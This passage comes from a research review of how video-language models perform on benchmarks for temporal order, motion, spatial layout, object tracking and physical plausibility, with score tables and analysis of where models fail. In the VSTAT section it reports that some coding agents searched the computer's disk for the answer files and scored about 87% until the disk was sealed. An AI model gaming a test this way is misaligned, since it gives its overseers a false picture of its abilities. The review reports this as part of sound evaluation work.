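
It is zero when reversal changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

| Accuracy, % | Forwards or backwards (two video sets) | Choose the video for a caption | Choose the caption for a video | Selected questions |
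|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 and 54.0 | 56.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4 and 52.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 50.0 and 51.6 | 53.4 | 66.6 | 49.6 |
| Chance | 50.0 and 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 39.3 |

Nearly all the open models gave the same answer to every video in the first task. These are old models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

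Xue and colleagues also trained models with a reward for noticing a video's direction. The model describes each video several times and the reversed version once. Each description earns points for agreeing with a reference answer and up to half a point for differing from the description of the reversed video. Unlike the frame-order bonus in *Video-R1*, this reward can vary between answers to the same question, so it doesn't cancel out. Qwen2-VL improved from 50.0% to 69.1% on one set of forwards-or-backwards videos, but Qwen2.5-VL reached only 51.4%. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen2.5-VL gained 4.5 points, and the same training without the reversal reward lowered its score slightly.

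People sometimes misjudge whether a clip is playing forwards or in reverse. Hanyu and colleagues (2023) showed ten people 360 everyday clips of three seconds, both forwards and in reverse. Participants misjudged 9% of the ordinary clips and 39% of the reversed ones. They did much better on clips of things falling, scattering or moving forwards and of hands cutting or adding material, and worst on back-and-forth motion. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) kept 212 clips on which people largely agreed, and used each one both forwards and in reverse.

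People scored 89.2% on these clips, which were chosen because people find them clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 59.9%, and GPT-4o 52.6%. Qwen2-VL labeled every clip as playing forward. Choosing clips this way widens the gap between people and models, but it doesn't explain why the models stayed near chance. Some models also describe a reversed clip as if it were playing normally, which a later section covers.

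### Shapes made of moving dots

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, removed every cue that a single frame could provide. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, has 451 videos of black and white dots that hide a word, an object or a moving scene. For words and objects, the dots inside the shape drift one way and those outside drift the other way. If N₁ and N₂ are two random patterns and v is the speed, the pixel at (x, y) in frame t is

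N₁(x, y + vt) inside the shape, and N₂(x, y − vt) outside it

Each frame looks like television static. When the video plays, viewers group the dots that move together and see a shape. Six people identified 98% of the contents. Every model scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

People also score 0% at one frame per second, because the dots move too far between frames for the eye to match them. Their accuracy rises to 12.8% at five frames per second, 59.4% at ten and 95.0% at twenty. Upadhyay and colleagues tested four models, none newer than early 2025, at the same rates, and all four stayed at 0% up to 30 frames per second.

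They then computed the movement between frames with a standard program that predates deep learning, and drew the outlines of the moving regions onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL's rose to 51.5%. The models could therefore name many of the shapes once the program had extracted the motion, though both stayed below 4% on moving scenes.

Training two models on 400 of the videos did not help. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the networks' design prevents them from perceiving such patterns. This is plausible, because an encoder that summarises each frame or pair of frames separately discards the dots' exact positions before the model can compare them across the clip. But failing to learn from so few examples doesn't show that the design is at fault.

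### Do more frames help?

At one frame per second, a model receives about eight frames of a TimeBlind clip, which may be too few to judge how fast someone is chopping. Raising the frame rate would test this directly.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, ran it on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction or a button flashing on a screen. In a sample of 300 questions, 88% of the events that decide the answer lasted a second or less. The table combines their results with those of Li, Zhao and colleagues:

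| Test and model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 (Moment-Video) or 10 (TimeBlind) | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TimeBlind, whole items, %** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 | |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 | |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 | |
| Molmo2, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 | |
| **Moment-Video, %** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
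| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

Raising the sampling rate from one frame per second to five improves every model's score, with gains of 8 to 11 points for the Gemini models. Above five, scores mostly level off or fall. One reason on Moment-Video is that models that receive a sequence of images are limited to 128 frames, and a 10-second clip at 16 frames per second already exceeds that limit.

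ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, run with its default video settings, had the best score in Moment-Video's main results, at 39.6%. People scored 84.3% on a sample of 200 questions. The scoring is strict for models, which get credit for a multiple-choice question only if they pick the right option under several different orderings of the options.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether missing frames explain the remaining errors by having two people check the frames that open-weight models received at eight per second. The frames were enough to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

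Counting was the hardest task. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 19.7% of the counting questions correctly at one frame per second and 30.1% at five, while people answered 82.4% correctly. Shuffling the frames cut the counting score of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 from 21.4% to 11.0%, but its score for noticing whether an event happened stayed at about 29%. This makes sense because a model can notice a flash in any frame, but it has to know which frames are neighbours to tell one flash from two.

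Other studies also found little or no gain from more frames. *Beyond Description* (2025) raised the sampling rate to eight frames per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro and sixteen for Qwen3-VL, and both improved only marginally on questions about fine physical actions. In *HumanMoveVQA* (2026), a version of Qwen3-VL trained on human movement became slightly worse at ordering events as its input grew from 16 to 64 frames.

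A fairer way to choose the frame rate is to base it on how many frames a person needs. In FPS-Bench, which *FastBench* (2026) describes, annotators find the lowest frame rate at which they can verify each answer. If a model fails above that rate, sparse sampling doesn't explain the failure.

### Does the encoder lose the information, or does the language model?

If the frames are sufficient, the fault lies somewhere between the vision encoder and the answer. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers trained on the output of one part of a model. If a probe can learn to tell a brightening scene from a darkening one, that output contains the information needed to distinguish them.

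In *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with probes, which are classifiers trained on the visual features just before they enter the language model. They made test videos by joining clips of, for instance, a person, a cat and a flower in different orders, by reversing footage of a flower blooming, and by gradually brightening or darkening an image. The probes were over 90% accurate in most cases, while the complete models struggled to reach 70%.

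Li, Liu and colleagues then replaced the frames with detailed captions, so the language models only had to read text. The two small models still missed many questions about order and did no better than guessing on changes of shape and brightness. Language models with more than 70 billion parameters did much better with the same captions. Training one of the small video models on text-only questions about sequences of captions raised its TempCompass score by 5.3 points. The researchers concluded that the language model was the main bottleneck.

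Their videos were easy for an encoder, though, because a cat and a flower look different in any frame. A probe that reads the features frame by frame can recover the order even if the encoder captures no movement.

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, used the harder forwards-or-backwards test from *Which Way Does Time Flow?* and reached a different conclusion. They compared encoders that treat frames largely one at a time with encoders trained to relate frames to each other:

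| What they tested | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL (mostly single frames) | 50.7 |
| Probe on V-JEPA-H (relates frames) | 88.8 |
| Probe on InternVideo2 before it learned to match videos with text | 81.1 |
| Probe on InternVideo2 after it learned to match videos with text | 49.5 |
| Complete Qwen2.5-VL, after training on the task | 49.3 |
| Complete InternVideo2 model, after training on the task | 50.0 |
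| People | 89.2 |

The Qwen encoder's low result is partly due to the probe, which combines the features of all the frames without marking when each one occurred. The probe can succeed only if the encoder has already put timing into the features. The complete Qwen model doesn't have this limitation, because its language model receives the frames in order, but it still stayed at chance after training.

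InternVideo2 loses information about the direction of time in two places, one of which is the encoder's last layers. A probe can detect the direction from the middle layers of both versions of the encoder, but in the version trained to match videos with text, the signal drops after the 25th layer and is gone by the end. This is probably because captions rarely depend on which way a video plays.

The other is the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. The original connector, a Q-Former, condenses all the features into a fixed number of learned summaries. Han and colleagues replaced it with a simple two-layer network and varied what it averaged away, using the earlier version of the encoder:

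| Connector | 256 visual tokens, % | 1,024 visual tokens, % |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | near 50 | near 50 |
| Simple network, averages over time | 78.8 | 91.8 |
| Simple network, keeps all 16 time steps | 92.0 | 95.1 |

With 256 tokens, a model can keep 16 time steps with a 4 × 4 grid for each, or average them to four time steps with an 8 × 8 grid for each. For this task, finer timing helped more than finer spatial detail.

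A model that combined the better encoder, the connector that keeps all 16 time steps and a larger set of training data reached 98.1%, above the human score. The same model trained without forwards-or-backwards examples scored 50.7%, so the language model has to learn to use the signal even when the encoder and connector preserve it. Some of the extra training clips came from Moments in Time, which also supplied the test clips, and this may have raised the score. But the 95.1% in the table came from training on a different collection.

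The skill transferred little to other tests. The added examples raised scores by up to 6.0 points on a test of movement direction and up to 1.3 on TVBench, while scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

### How order travels through the language model

Studies that trace information inside the language model help explain how it can represent order. *Causality Matters* (2025) reports that position codes have limited influence on the model's understanding of time, and that the order in which the frames arrive matters more. Tokens from later frames can draw on earlier frames, but not the reverse, and this asymmetry builds up a representation of order from layer to layer.

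*Map the Flow* (2025) finds that static concepts, such as objects, emerge in earlier layers and temporal concepts in deeper ones. Information from the video then passes into the words of the question, and from there to the answer, mostly through the answer options. *CircuitProbe* (2025) blocked connections between tokens and found a similar division, in which general context forms in the early and middle layers and object details enter later.

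These results concern models that mostly receive frames that are easy to tell apart. They show how a model can work out that the pan appeared before the onion, but its deeper layers can't recover a movement that the encoder never captured.

### Different abilities fail in different places

TimeBlind sorts its items into three groups. Events include actions and changes of state, such as opening or closing. Attributes cover how something happens, including its speed, direction, force and number of repetitions. Logic covers the relative timing of events, their causes, and comparisons such as which action took longer.

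| Whole items right, % | Events | Attributes | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.5 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 58.3 | 32.4 | 48.4 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion parameters | 55.4 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 45.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 |

The evidence suggests that the language model is the weak point in ordering events that look different from each other. At the same number of frames per second, the small open model Molmo2 matches the proprietary models on events but is far behind on logic. Reasoning before answering also helps, which it could not do if the models lacked the information they needed. On a 30% sample of the items, it raised Qwen3-VL's score from 25.6% to 36.1% and GPT-5's from 46.7% to 50.0%.

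Sparse sampling is the first obstacle to perceiving brief events, and sampling at five frames per second removes much of the problem. The remaining errors, and most counting errors, occur because models misread frames that contain the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not establish which part of the model causes this.

Models' failure to tell a clip from its reverse comes mainly from the encoder and the connector, as the jump from chance to 95% shows. Their failure to perceive shapes in moving dots probably arises even earlier in processing. Their difficulty with camera movement may also begin in these early stages. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people named the direction of camera movement correctly 98% of the time, while eight models did so between 14% and 24% of the time, where chance is 17%.

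Whether models perceive speed is the least settled question. All four models do worst on attributes, but that group mixes speed with force, direction and repetition. The published frame-rate results for TimeBlind combine all the items, and neither Li, Liu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues trained a probe to read speed. A model that can't tell fast chopping from slow may be getting too few frames, or its encoder may not register the difference.

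## Can models keep track of where things are and how they change?

A viewer who correctly sees the knife move towards the fruit bowl still has to remember where it went. This is easier than usual because the kitchen camera stays still. If the cook wore the camera, the bowl would move across the picture whenever the cook's head turned, and the viewer would have to work out that the bowl itself had not moved.

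Researchers test whether models can judge distance, direction and layout from a moving camera, follow an object or a hidden state through a series of changes, and work out how things move when the viewer is moving too. A model can do fairly well on one of these tasks and no better than chance on another.

### Layout from a moving camera

Most work on layout starts from VSI-Bench, the benchmark whose text patterns Brown and colleagues exploited. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it from 288 videos in three public collections of 3D-scanned interiors, such as homes, offices and factories. Because the scans record where everything is, a program could write most of the roughly 5,000 questions. Four of the eight tasks concern arrangement: counting objects, finding the nearest one, giving a direction from an imagined standing point, and completing a route. Three involve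 measurements: object size, room size, and the distance between two objects. The last is putting objects in the order they appeared.

Measurements need partial credit. For a true value y and an answer ŷ, the score is the share of ten thresholds that the answer passes:

score = (1/10) × Σ_θ [ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], with θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

If the stove is 3 metres from the door and the model answers 2.5, the relative error is 17%, which passes seven of the ten thresholds and scores 70%. The same half-metre error on a true distance of 1 metre scores zero.

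People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models tested in 2024. On arrangement and order they scored between 94% and 100%. The gap was much narrower on measurements, since people are not very good at judging metres by eye either. Yang and colleagues also had Gemini explain a sample of its wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. About 71% came from spatial reasoning, such as taking up another viewpoint, and not from failing to recognise objects. (A model's explanation need not describe how it reached the answer, so this is suggestive at best.)

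Some open-weight models have since passed 60% on VSI-Bench. *ReVSI* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust such scores. The benchmark's answers come from 3D scans that sometimes miss objects plainly visible in the video or get their sizes wrong, so some answers are wrong. The questions also assume that the model has the whole video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, and the object in question may not appear in any of them. *ReVSI* provides hand-made labels for 381 scenes and separate answer sets for 16, 32, 64 and all frames. It also tests models on videos from which every frame showing a certain object has been removed, asking how many of that object there were, to which the right answer is always zero.

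| | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | Answers "zero" when the object is gone, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 (sample) | not tested | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 74.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 60.8 | 54.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 61.8 | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| Cambrian-S, 7 billion | 67.5 | 49.1 | 1.1 |
| Most frequent answer every time | 34.0 | 31.4 | |

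Cambrian-S, a model trained on spatial questions, has the highest score on the old benchmark and the lowest of the five on the new one. It almost never answered zero, even when the video was entirely black. *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) similarly reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same spatial data scored 14.9 points lower on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench, while its base model scored 6.3 points lower. ReVSI's less predictable questions account for some of the drop in both models.

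The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 73.9 on object size but 34.9 on relative direction, where always picking the most frequent answer gives 31.9. Gemini 3 Pro reached 56.0 on relative direction. Working out what is behind you when you face a fridge requires the video, but a model can roughly estimate the fridge's size without it. InternVL3.5 scored 48.6 on object size when shown only a black screen.

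*Cambrian-S* (2025; ICLR 2026), which shares several researchers with VSI-Bench, also introduced two tests on long videos. VSI-Super Recall tests whether a model remembers things it saw earlier, and VSI-Super Count tests whether it can count objects across many rooms. For these tests, the team added "predictive sensing", in which the model predicts the next frame in encoded form and uses the errors to manage its memory.

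In reply, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) ran a SigLIP image encoder on each frame separately, with no language model and no memory, and solved Recall almost perfectly. For Count, it played each ten-minute video up to five times in a row. Repeating a video doesn't change the number of different chairs in it, but the Cambrian-S counting method relied largely on the camera never returning to a room. The scores on both tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a model keeps a map of where it has been.

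### A kilometre on foot

*KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial tracking across neighbourhoods rather than rooms. It has 1,000 five-option questions about stretches of up to ten minutes, or roughly a kilometre, from 235 YouTube walking tours. Google's visual positioning service, which matches a picture against Street View, supplied the location and camera direction for each second of video. The questions cover how far away a landmark is, which way the camera faces at the end, which turns the walker took, which line on a map shows the route, how far the end is from the start in a straight line, and whether the walker revisited any place.

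Eighteen people answered a sample of 337 questions and averaged 71.3%. GPT-5, the best of the five models, scored 45% with 32 frames and 57% with as many as it could accept. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 38% with either 32 or 600 frames. Thirty-two frames from ten minutes of video are about 19 seconds apart, and a walker can easily turn a corner in that time. A version of Gemini given only blank frames scored at chance.

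Two of the models beat the people at recognising when the walker had returned to an earlier place. People often answered that the walker had not been there before, which was nearly always wrong because only 11 of the questions had no loop. The models' written reasoning suggests that they compared the last frame with all the earlier ones, which is easier for a system with every frame in its input than for a person who has to remember them. The method is also brittle. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed one loop after mistaking a second statue for the one at the end of the walk.

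Elsewhere, the models relied on reading text. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right route 28.6% of the time when the maps had street names and 18.4% when they did not (chance is 20%).

Without signs, a model has to add up turns to keep track of the camera's heading. If the walker starts facing north, turns right, then half left, the camera faces north-east, and missing one turn makes every later heading wrong. The shell game is the simplest form of the same problem, with swaps in place of turns.

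### The shell game by hand

A ball goes under one of three identical cups, and someone swaps the cups in pairs. *MET-Bench* (2025) describes the game as a hidden state that each swap updates. Number the places 1, 2 and 3 from the left and let s be the place of the ball. When the cups at places a and b change places:

- if s = a, then s becomes b
- if s = b, then s becomes a
- otherwise s stays as it is

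In this example, the ball starts in the middle. The last column shows what a viewer would believe if they misread only the first swap.

| Time | Cups that change places | True place of the ball | Place after one misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | none | 2 | 2 |
| 2–4 s | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 (read as 1 and 3) |
| 4–6 s | 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6–8 s | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 8–10 s | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10–12 s | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |

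The viewer has to store only one number, the ball's position. If the question came only at the end and could be about any cup, the viewer would have to store the whole arrangement. The viewer still has to watch the second swap, which doesn't move the ball, to see that it involves the other two cups.

Errors pile up quickly. The three possible swaps send the ball to three different places, so the first misreading always puts it in the wrong one, and only another misreading can put it right again, by luck. Suppose the viewer reads each swap correctly with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other two swaps at random. After n swaps the chance of a right answer is

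P(right) = 1/3 + 2/3 × ((3p − 1)/2)ⁿ

With five swaps, a viewer who reads 90% of swaps correctly finds the ball 63% of the time. One who reads 70% correctly finds it 37% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. Finding it 91% of the time requires reading about 98% of swaps correctly. A model that scores near 33% on five swaps may therefore still read many individual swaps correctly.

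Sparse frames can make the shell game unsolvable. If one frame falls just before a swap and the next just after it, both show three identical cups in the same places, so a viewer can't tell which pair moved, or whether any did. At one frame per second, a half-second swap has a 50% chance of falling entirely between two frames. If the viewer knows only that one such swap took place, the ball is equally likely to be under any of the three cups.

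Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, state a rule for when the frames suffice. Let d be the furthest any cup moves between two frames and Δ the smallest distance between cups. The rule is

2d < Δ

If cups are at least Δ apart in one frame and each moves at most d before the next, every cup stays within d of its own old position and at least Δ − d from any other cup's. When 2d < Δ, its own old position is always the nearest, so matching each cup to the nearest earlier position identifies it correctly. With cups 30 centimetres apart, a viewer could mistake a cup for its neighbour if it moved 15 centimetres or more between frames.

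### Models at the shell game

Liu and Lee based VET-Bench on this game. It has 50 computer-rendered videos of cups and 50 of face-down cards. Each video shows three identical objects and five two-second swaps, so one frame per second is the minimum a model needs to follow them. No single frame reveals the target or the swap.

The Liu and Lee project page lists scores for 16 models, all near the 33% expected from guessing, including 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, but accuracy dropped substantially after one. That drop is better evidence of a perceptual failure than the five-swap score. With only two cups, the models still did no better than guessing. The Gemini 3 models made an unusual error when nobody moved the cups. They correctly answered where the ball was at the start, but when asked where it was at the end, they described swaps that never took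 place.

Older shell-game clips had made models look better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the 189 in Google DeepMind's Perception Test. Liu and Lee removed clips with see-through or distinguishable cups, then clips without a shuffle or without exactly three cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the remaining 65.

Part of the difficulty may come from the transformer architecture. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects through videos of arbitrary length is NC¹-complete, which means that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do it in one pass if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. Each swap depends on the result of the last, and a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps. A model that writes down intermediate results gets more steps. The theorem does not cover three cups and five swaps, so it can't by itself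 explain the scores on VET-Bench.

Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters stayed at chance after 60 passes through 500 cup videos when it was trained only on the final answer. Molmo2, which Clark and colleagues had trained to point at objects, did much better once it learned to write out the target's coordinates for every half-second of video before answering. It scored 91% after training on 300 text-only examples with made-up trajectories. When it failed, the trajectory it wrote usually jumped from one cup to another. Gemini 3 Pro also writes out the swaps, often in perfect logical order, but it sees the swaps wrongly, so writing them out doesn't help.

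### Hidden states in longer and messier videos

Tests with cups are narrow, and *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark, VSTAT, with 39 tasks, 834 clips and 1,500 questions. Of the clips, 450 were rendered in nine simulated settings, 304 came from YouTube, and the researchers recorded the other 80. One task asks for the net number of pages a reader turned forwards. Others ask the viewer to name the word someone types on a keyboard, find where one small piece of a Rubik's cube ends up, or say which basketball player took the most shots.

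Yu and colleagues sorted the questions by what the viewer must track (a count, a location or an attribute) and how the viewer must store it (as one value, a sequence, a set, or a table that links each player to a number). People wrote and checked the answers. Multiple-choice answers count as right or wrong, and numerical ones earn partial credit as in VSI-Bench.

| | All questions | Rendered videos only |
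|---|---|---|
| People | 90.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 44.4 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Most frequent answer every time | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2, 8 billion parameters | 35.1 | 27.7 |
| Molmo2, 4 billion | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Cambrian-S, 7 billion | 34.2 | 39.6 |
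| Molmo2, 8 billion | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 33.2 | 29.2 |
| MiMo-VL, 7 billion | 31.2 | 24.3 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.1V, 9 billion, reasoning | 30.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, reasoning | 28.2 | 26.1 |
| Random choice (multiple-choice only) | 26.1 | 26.4 |

The people tested were members of the team and others who had not written the questions they answered. They could replay a clip as often as they liked but answer only once. They did best on the rendered videos and worst, at 82.8, on the recorded ones. The "most frequent answer" row is a demanding baseline because it uses the answer key to pick the best fixed answer for each task, so a model can get some information from the video and still score below it. Even so, the best model is less than seven points above this baseline and 46 points below people.

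Yu and colleagues used simple rendered tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro to test whether models fail because of too few frames, poor reasoning or poor perception. They first repeated every frame of five-second clips five times, so that each event lasted at least a second and none could fall between samples. The score rose only from 51.4 to 53.6, against a fixed-answer baseline of 39.2. They then replaced the video with a written description of each step. For a task that asks how often the pink face of a rolling die touches the floor, the description gave the direction of each roll and the three visible faces. Gemini solved the tasks perfectly from the text, but with video it was reduced to guessing once the clips passed ten seconds.

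That is strong evidence about the three tasks where Yu and colleagues could write such an account. A basketball game is harder to put into writing, and a written account also spares the model from deciding what counts as an event. Still, their analysis of Gemini's reasoning on 70 questions supports the same conclusion. More than half the failures came from misreading an event. Others came from confusing one person with another. In a volleyball clip, for example, Gemini gave the same player a new shirt number at each touch of the ball. In a smaller group of failures, Gemini identified the swap correctly but then didn't update the ball's position.

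Yu and colleagues also tested systems that can write code or choose what to inspect, using one question per task. When the video was a file on a computer, some coding agents searched the disk for the answers and scored about 87%. After the researchers sealed off the disk, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 scored 53.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 37.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools scored 52.6. The fixed-answer baseline on this subset is 50.8. With only 39 questions, each is worth 2.6 points, so small differences between scores mean little.

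### Videos made to order

With generated video, researchers can control what happens in a clip, and the clips cannot have appeared in any model's training data. For *VGenST-Bench*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used video generators to make 1,200 realistic clips. A chain of language-model agents wrote a plan of the objects and their positions, then a timeline of events, then the prompts for the generators, and finally the questions. Two people checked every clip and every basic question and kept only those that both found valid.

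The clips vary in scale (a tabletop, a place visible from one spot, a larger environment), in perspective (through the eyes of someone in the scene or from outside) and in whether anything happens. That makes twelve combinations, each with its own task. Questions come at three levels:

1. Perception: whether an object is there, what it looks like, where in the frame it is.
2. Understanding the scene: identity over time, actions, counts, order, camera motion and layout.
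3. Reasoning: taking another person's viewpoint, predicting what comes next, or saying what would have happened otherwise.

A model gets credit for a multiple-choice question only if it answers correctly under every rotation of the options, so random guessing would score about 0.8%. People scored 99.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 85.9% and GPT-5.4 82.7%. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored 72.5%. Accuracy fell sharply from the first level to the third.

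Models had the most trouble with familiar kinds of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on matching several containers to their properties, but 71.4% on following a changing quantity, 73.4% on directions and 66.0% on combining landmarks into a layout. People scored at least 96% on every task, though as in TimeBlind, the screening partly explains their near-perfect average. The models still scored far higher than on VSTAT, probably because many of the questions can be answered from a few good frames.

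### When the viewer and the objects both move

Suppose a cyclist with a camera rides at 5 metres per second behind a runner who does 3. The runner is getting further from the starting line and closer to the cyclist, and grows larger in the picture while running away. Whether the distance is growing or shrinking depends on whose position counts. If x(t) is the runner's position, o(t) the viewer's, and R(t) the rotation that describes which way the viewer faces, then the runner's position as the viewer sees it is

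x′(t) = R(t)ᵀ (x(t) − o(t))

A model has to recover all three from flat images, or find some substitute.

*Learning to Reason in 4D* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSR-Bench, which tests whether models can track where things are and how they change. It has 1,484 questions about 575 everyday videos, each 20 seconds to two minutes long. Software estimates the camera's path, the objects' 3D tracks and, for people and animals, which way they face. Each question specifies a viewpoint, either the camera's or that of someone in the scene, and whether it stays where it was at one moment or moves with the camera or person. The possible answers describe how something changes over time, such as "keep nearly constant, then become larger". They give no measurements in metres because the software can recover shapes and paths from a single camera but not their true scale. People corrected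 the questions and answers afterwards.

To check whether their questions require depth, Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge which ones a viewer could answer from changes in the flat picture alone. It put 18% of their questions in this group, compared with 85% of the questions in VLM4D, an earlier test.

*4DThinker* (2026) gives scores on DSR-Bench of 31.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.9 for the model that Zhou and colleagues trained, and 62.0 for its own, which learns to form internal images of the moving scene as it reasons. Guessing gives about 20 on many of the question types. The model from Zhou and colleagues has 7 billion parameters and an added module that picks out the 3D information relevant to the question. Its scores show what a moving viewpoint costs:

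| Question | Viewpoint fixed | Viewpoint moving |
|---|---|---|
| How the distance changes | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| How the direction changes | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| How the speed changes | 73.8 | 60.6 |
| Which of two objects is faster | 72.0 | 37.1 |
| Which way the object is heading at the end | 35.5 | 35.1 |

Comparing two speeds is manageable from a fixed viewpoint, but doing so from a moving one is the hardest case. The model's overall gain over Gemini is less certain because its training questions came from the same pipeline as the test questions. It may have learned patterns specific to that pipeline, as happened with VSI-Bench.

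Answer keys are a weak point in this area too. *Pros4D* (2026) uses four other tests of moving scenes, including STI-Bench, which asks for numerical sizes, speeds and paths. *ReSTI* (2026) checked STI-Bench against its source data and found questions that leave out necessary information, as well as errors in timestamps and in the coordinate frame. A model that places a car correctly relative to the camera can be marked wrong if the answer key uses a different coordinate frame.

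## Do models understand causes, physical events and people's intentions?

A viewer can track the cook's hand from the knife to the burner, but needs commonsense to know why it moved. Researchers test commonsense with clips in which objects break physical laws and with questions about causes, alternatives, and people's feelings and needs. Some 2026 models match people on questions about feelings, but the models tested so far can barely tell a possible physical event from an impossible one.

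### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them events that break physical laws and measuring how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models, using 1,416 clips of about ten seconds made with a video-game engine. The clips test four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move without jumping, and cannot pass through each other. In every clip, something is hidden for a while, either behind another object or because the camera turns away.

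Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it:

| | Ball keeps its course | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

The brick and the ball's change of course each appear equally often in possible and impossible clips, so neither alone shows whether a clip is possible. The viewer has to check whether the ball's path is consistent with the presence or absence of the brick.

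Three people rated each clip for plausibility after ten practice clips that all obeyed physics. Their majority verdict was right on 96.4% of the 1,012 clips in the main set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best language model tested, scored 55.6% and GPT-4o scored 53.8%, with chance at 50%. These figures favor both people and models, because a majority of three corrects one person's mistakes and each model's figure is its best from a series of runs, about a dozen for most models. On 344 held-out clips, which each model answered in a single run, Gemini scored 56.1% and people scored 92.4%.

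Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models. Newer results cover smaller open models, which do no better. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave four such models one frame per second of each clip, and the models scored between 48.0% and 50.1%. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision-2, labeled most events possible regardless of what happened.

Wang and colleagues then tried to help the models without training them. For each test clip, their program picked three similar cases from a bank built from 3,482 other videos. Each case came with a physical rule and a list of signs that the rule holds or fails. The model also received a caption of the test clip and a list of its events. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose from 49.9% to 54.0%, the best result of the four, though a caption alone had brought it to 52.2%. With 1,012 clips, guessing would score within about three points of 50% in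 95% of tests, so the rise, though small, is probably real.

### Simulated scenes with computed answers

*Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIP-V, a test that shows in more detail than a yes-or-no verdict where a model goes wrong. It has 40 types of simulated scene, including gear trains, jugs pouring into glasses, shell games and chess pieces that move several at a time. A program draws each clip, which lasts at most ten seconds, and computes the answers from the same data. A second program recomputes every answer from the drawn scene. It found no mismatches among the million questions and caught all 120 wrong answers that the team had planted.

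Each clip has ten questions, spread over five steps of increasing difficulty. The last step asks about a scene that never took place, and the program finds the answer by running the simulation again with the change. Three people answered 7,720 of the questions:

| Step | Example | People, % | Best model on the same questions, % | Qwen3.6-27B on all test questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | How many gears are there? | 95.3 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
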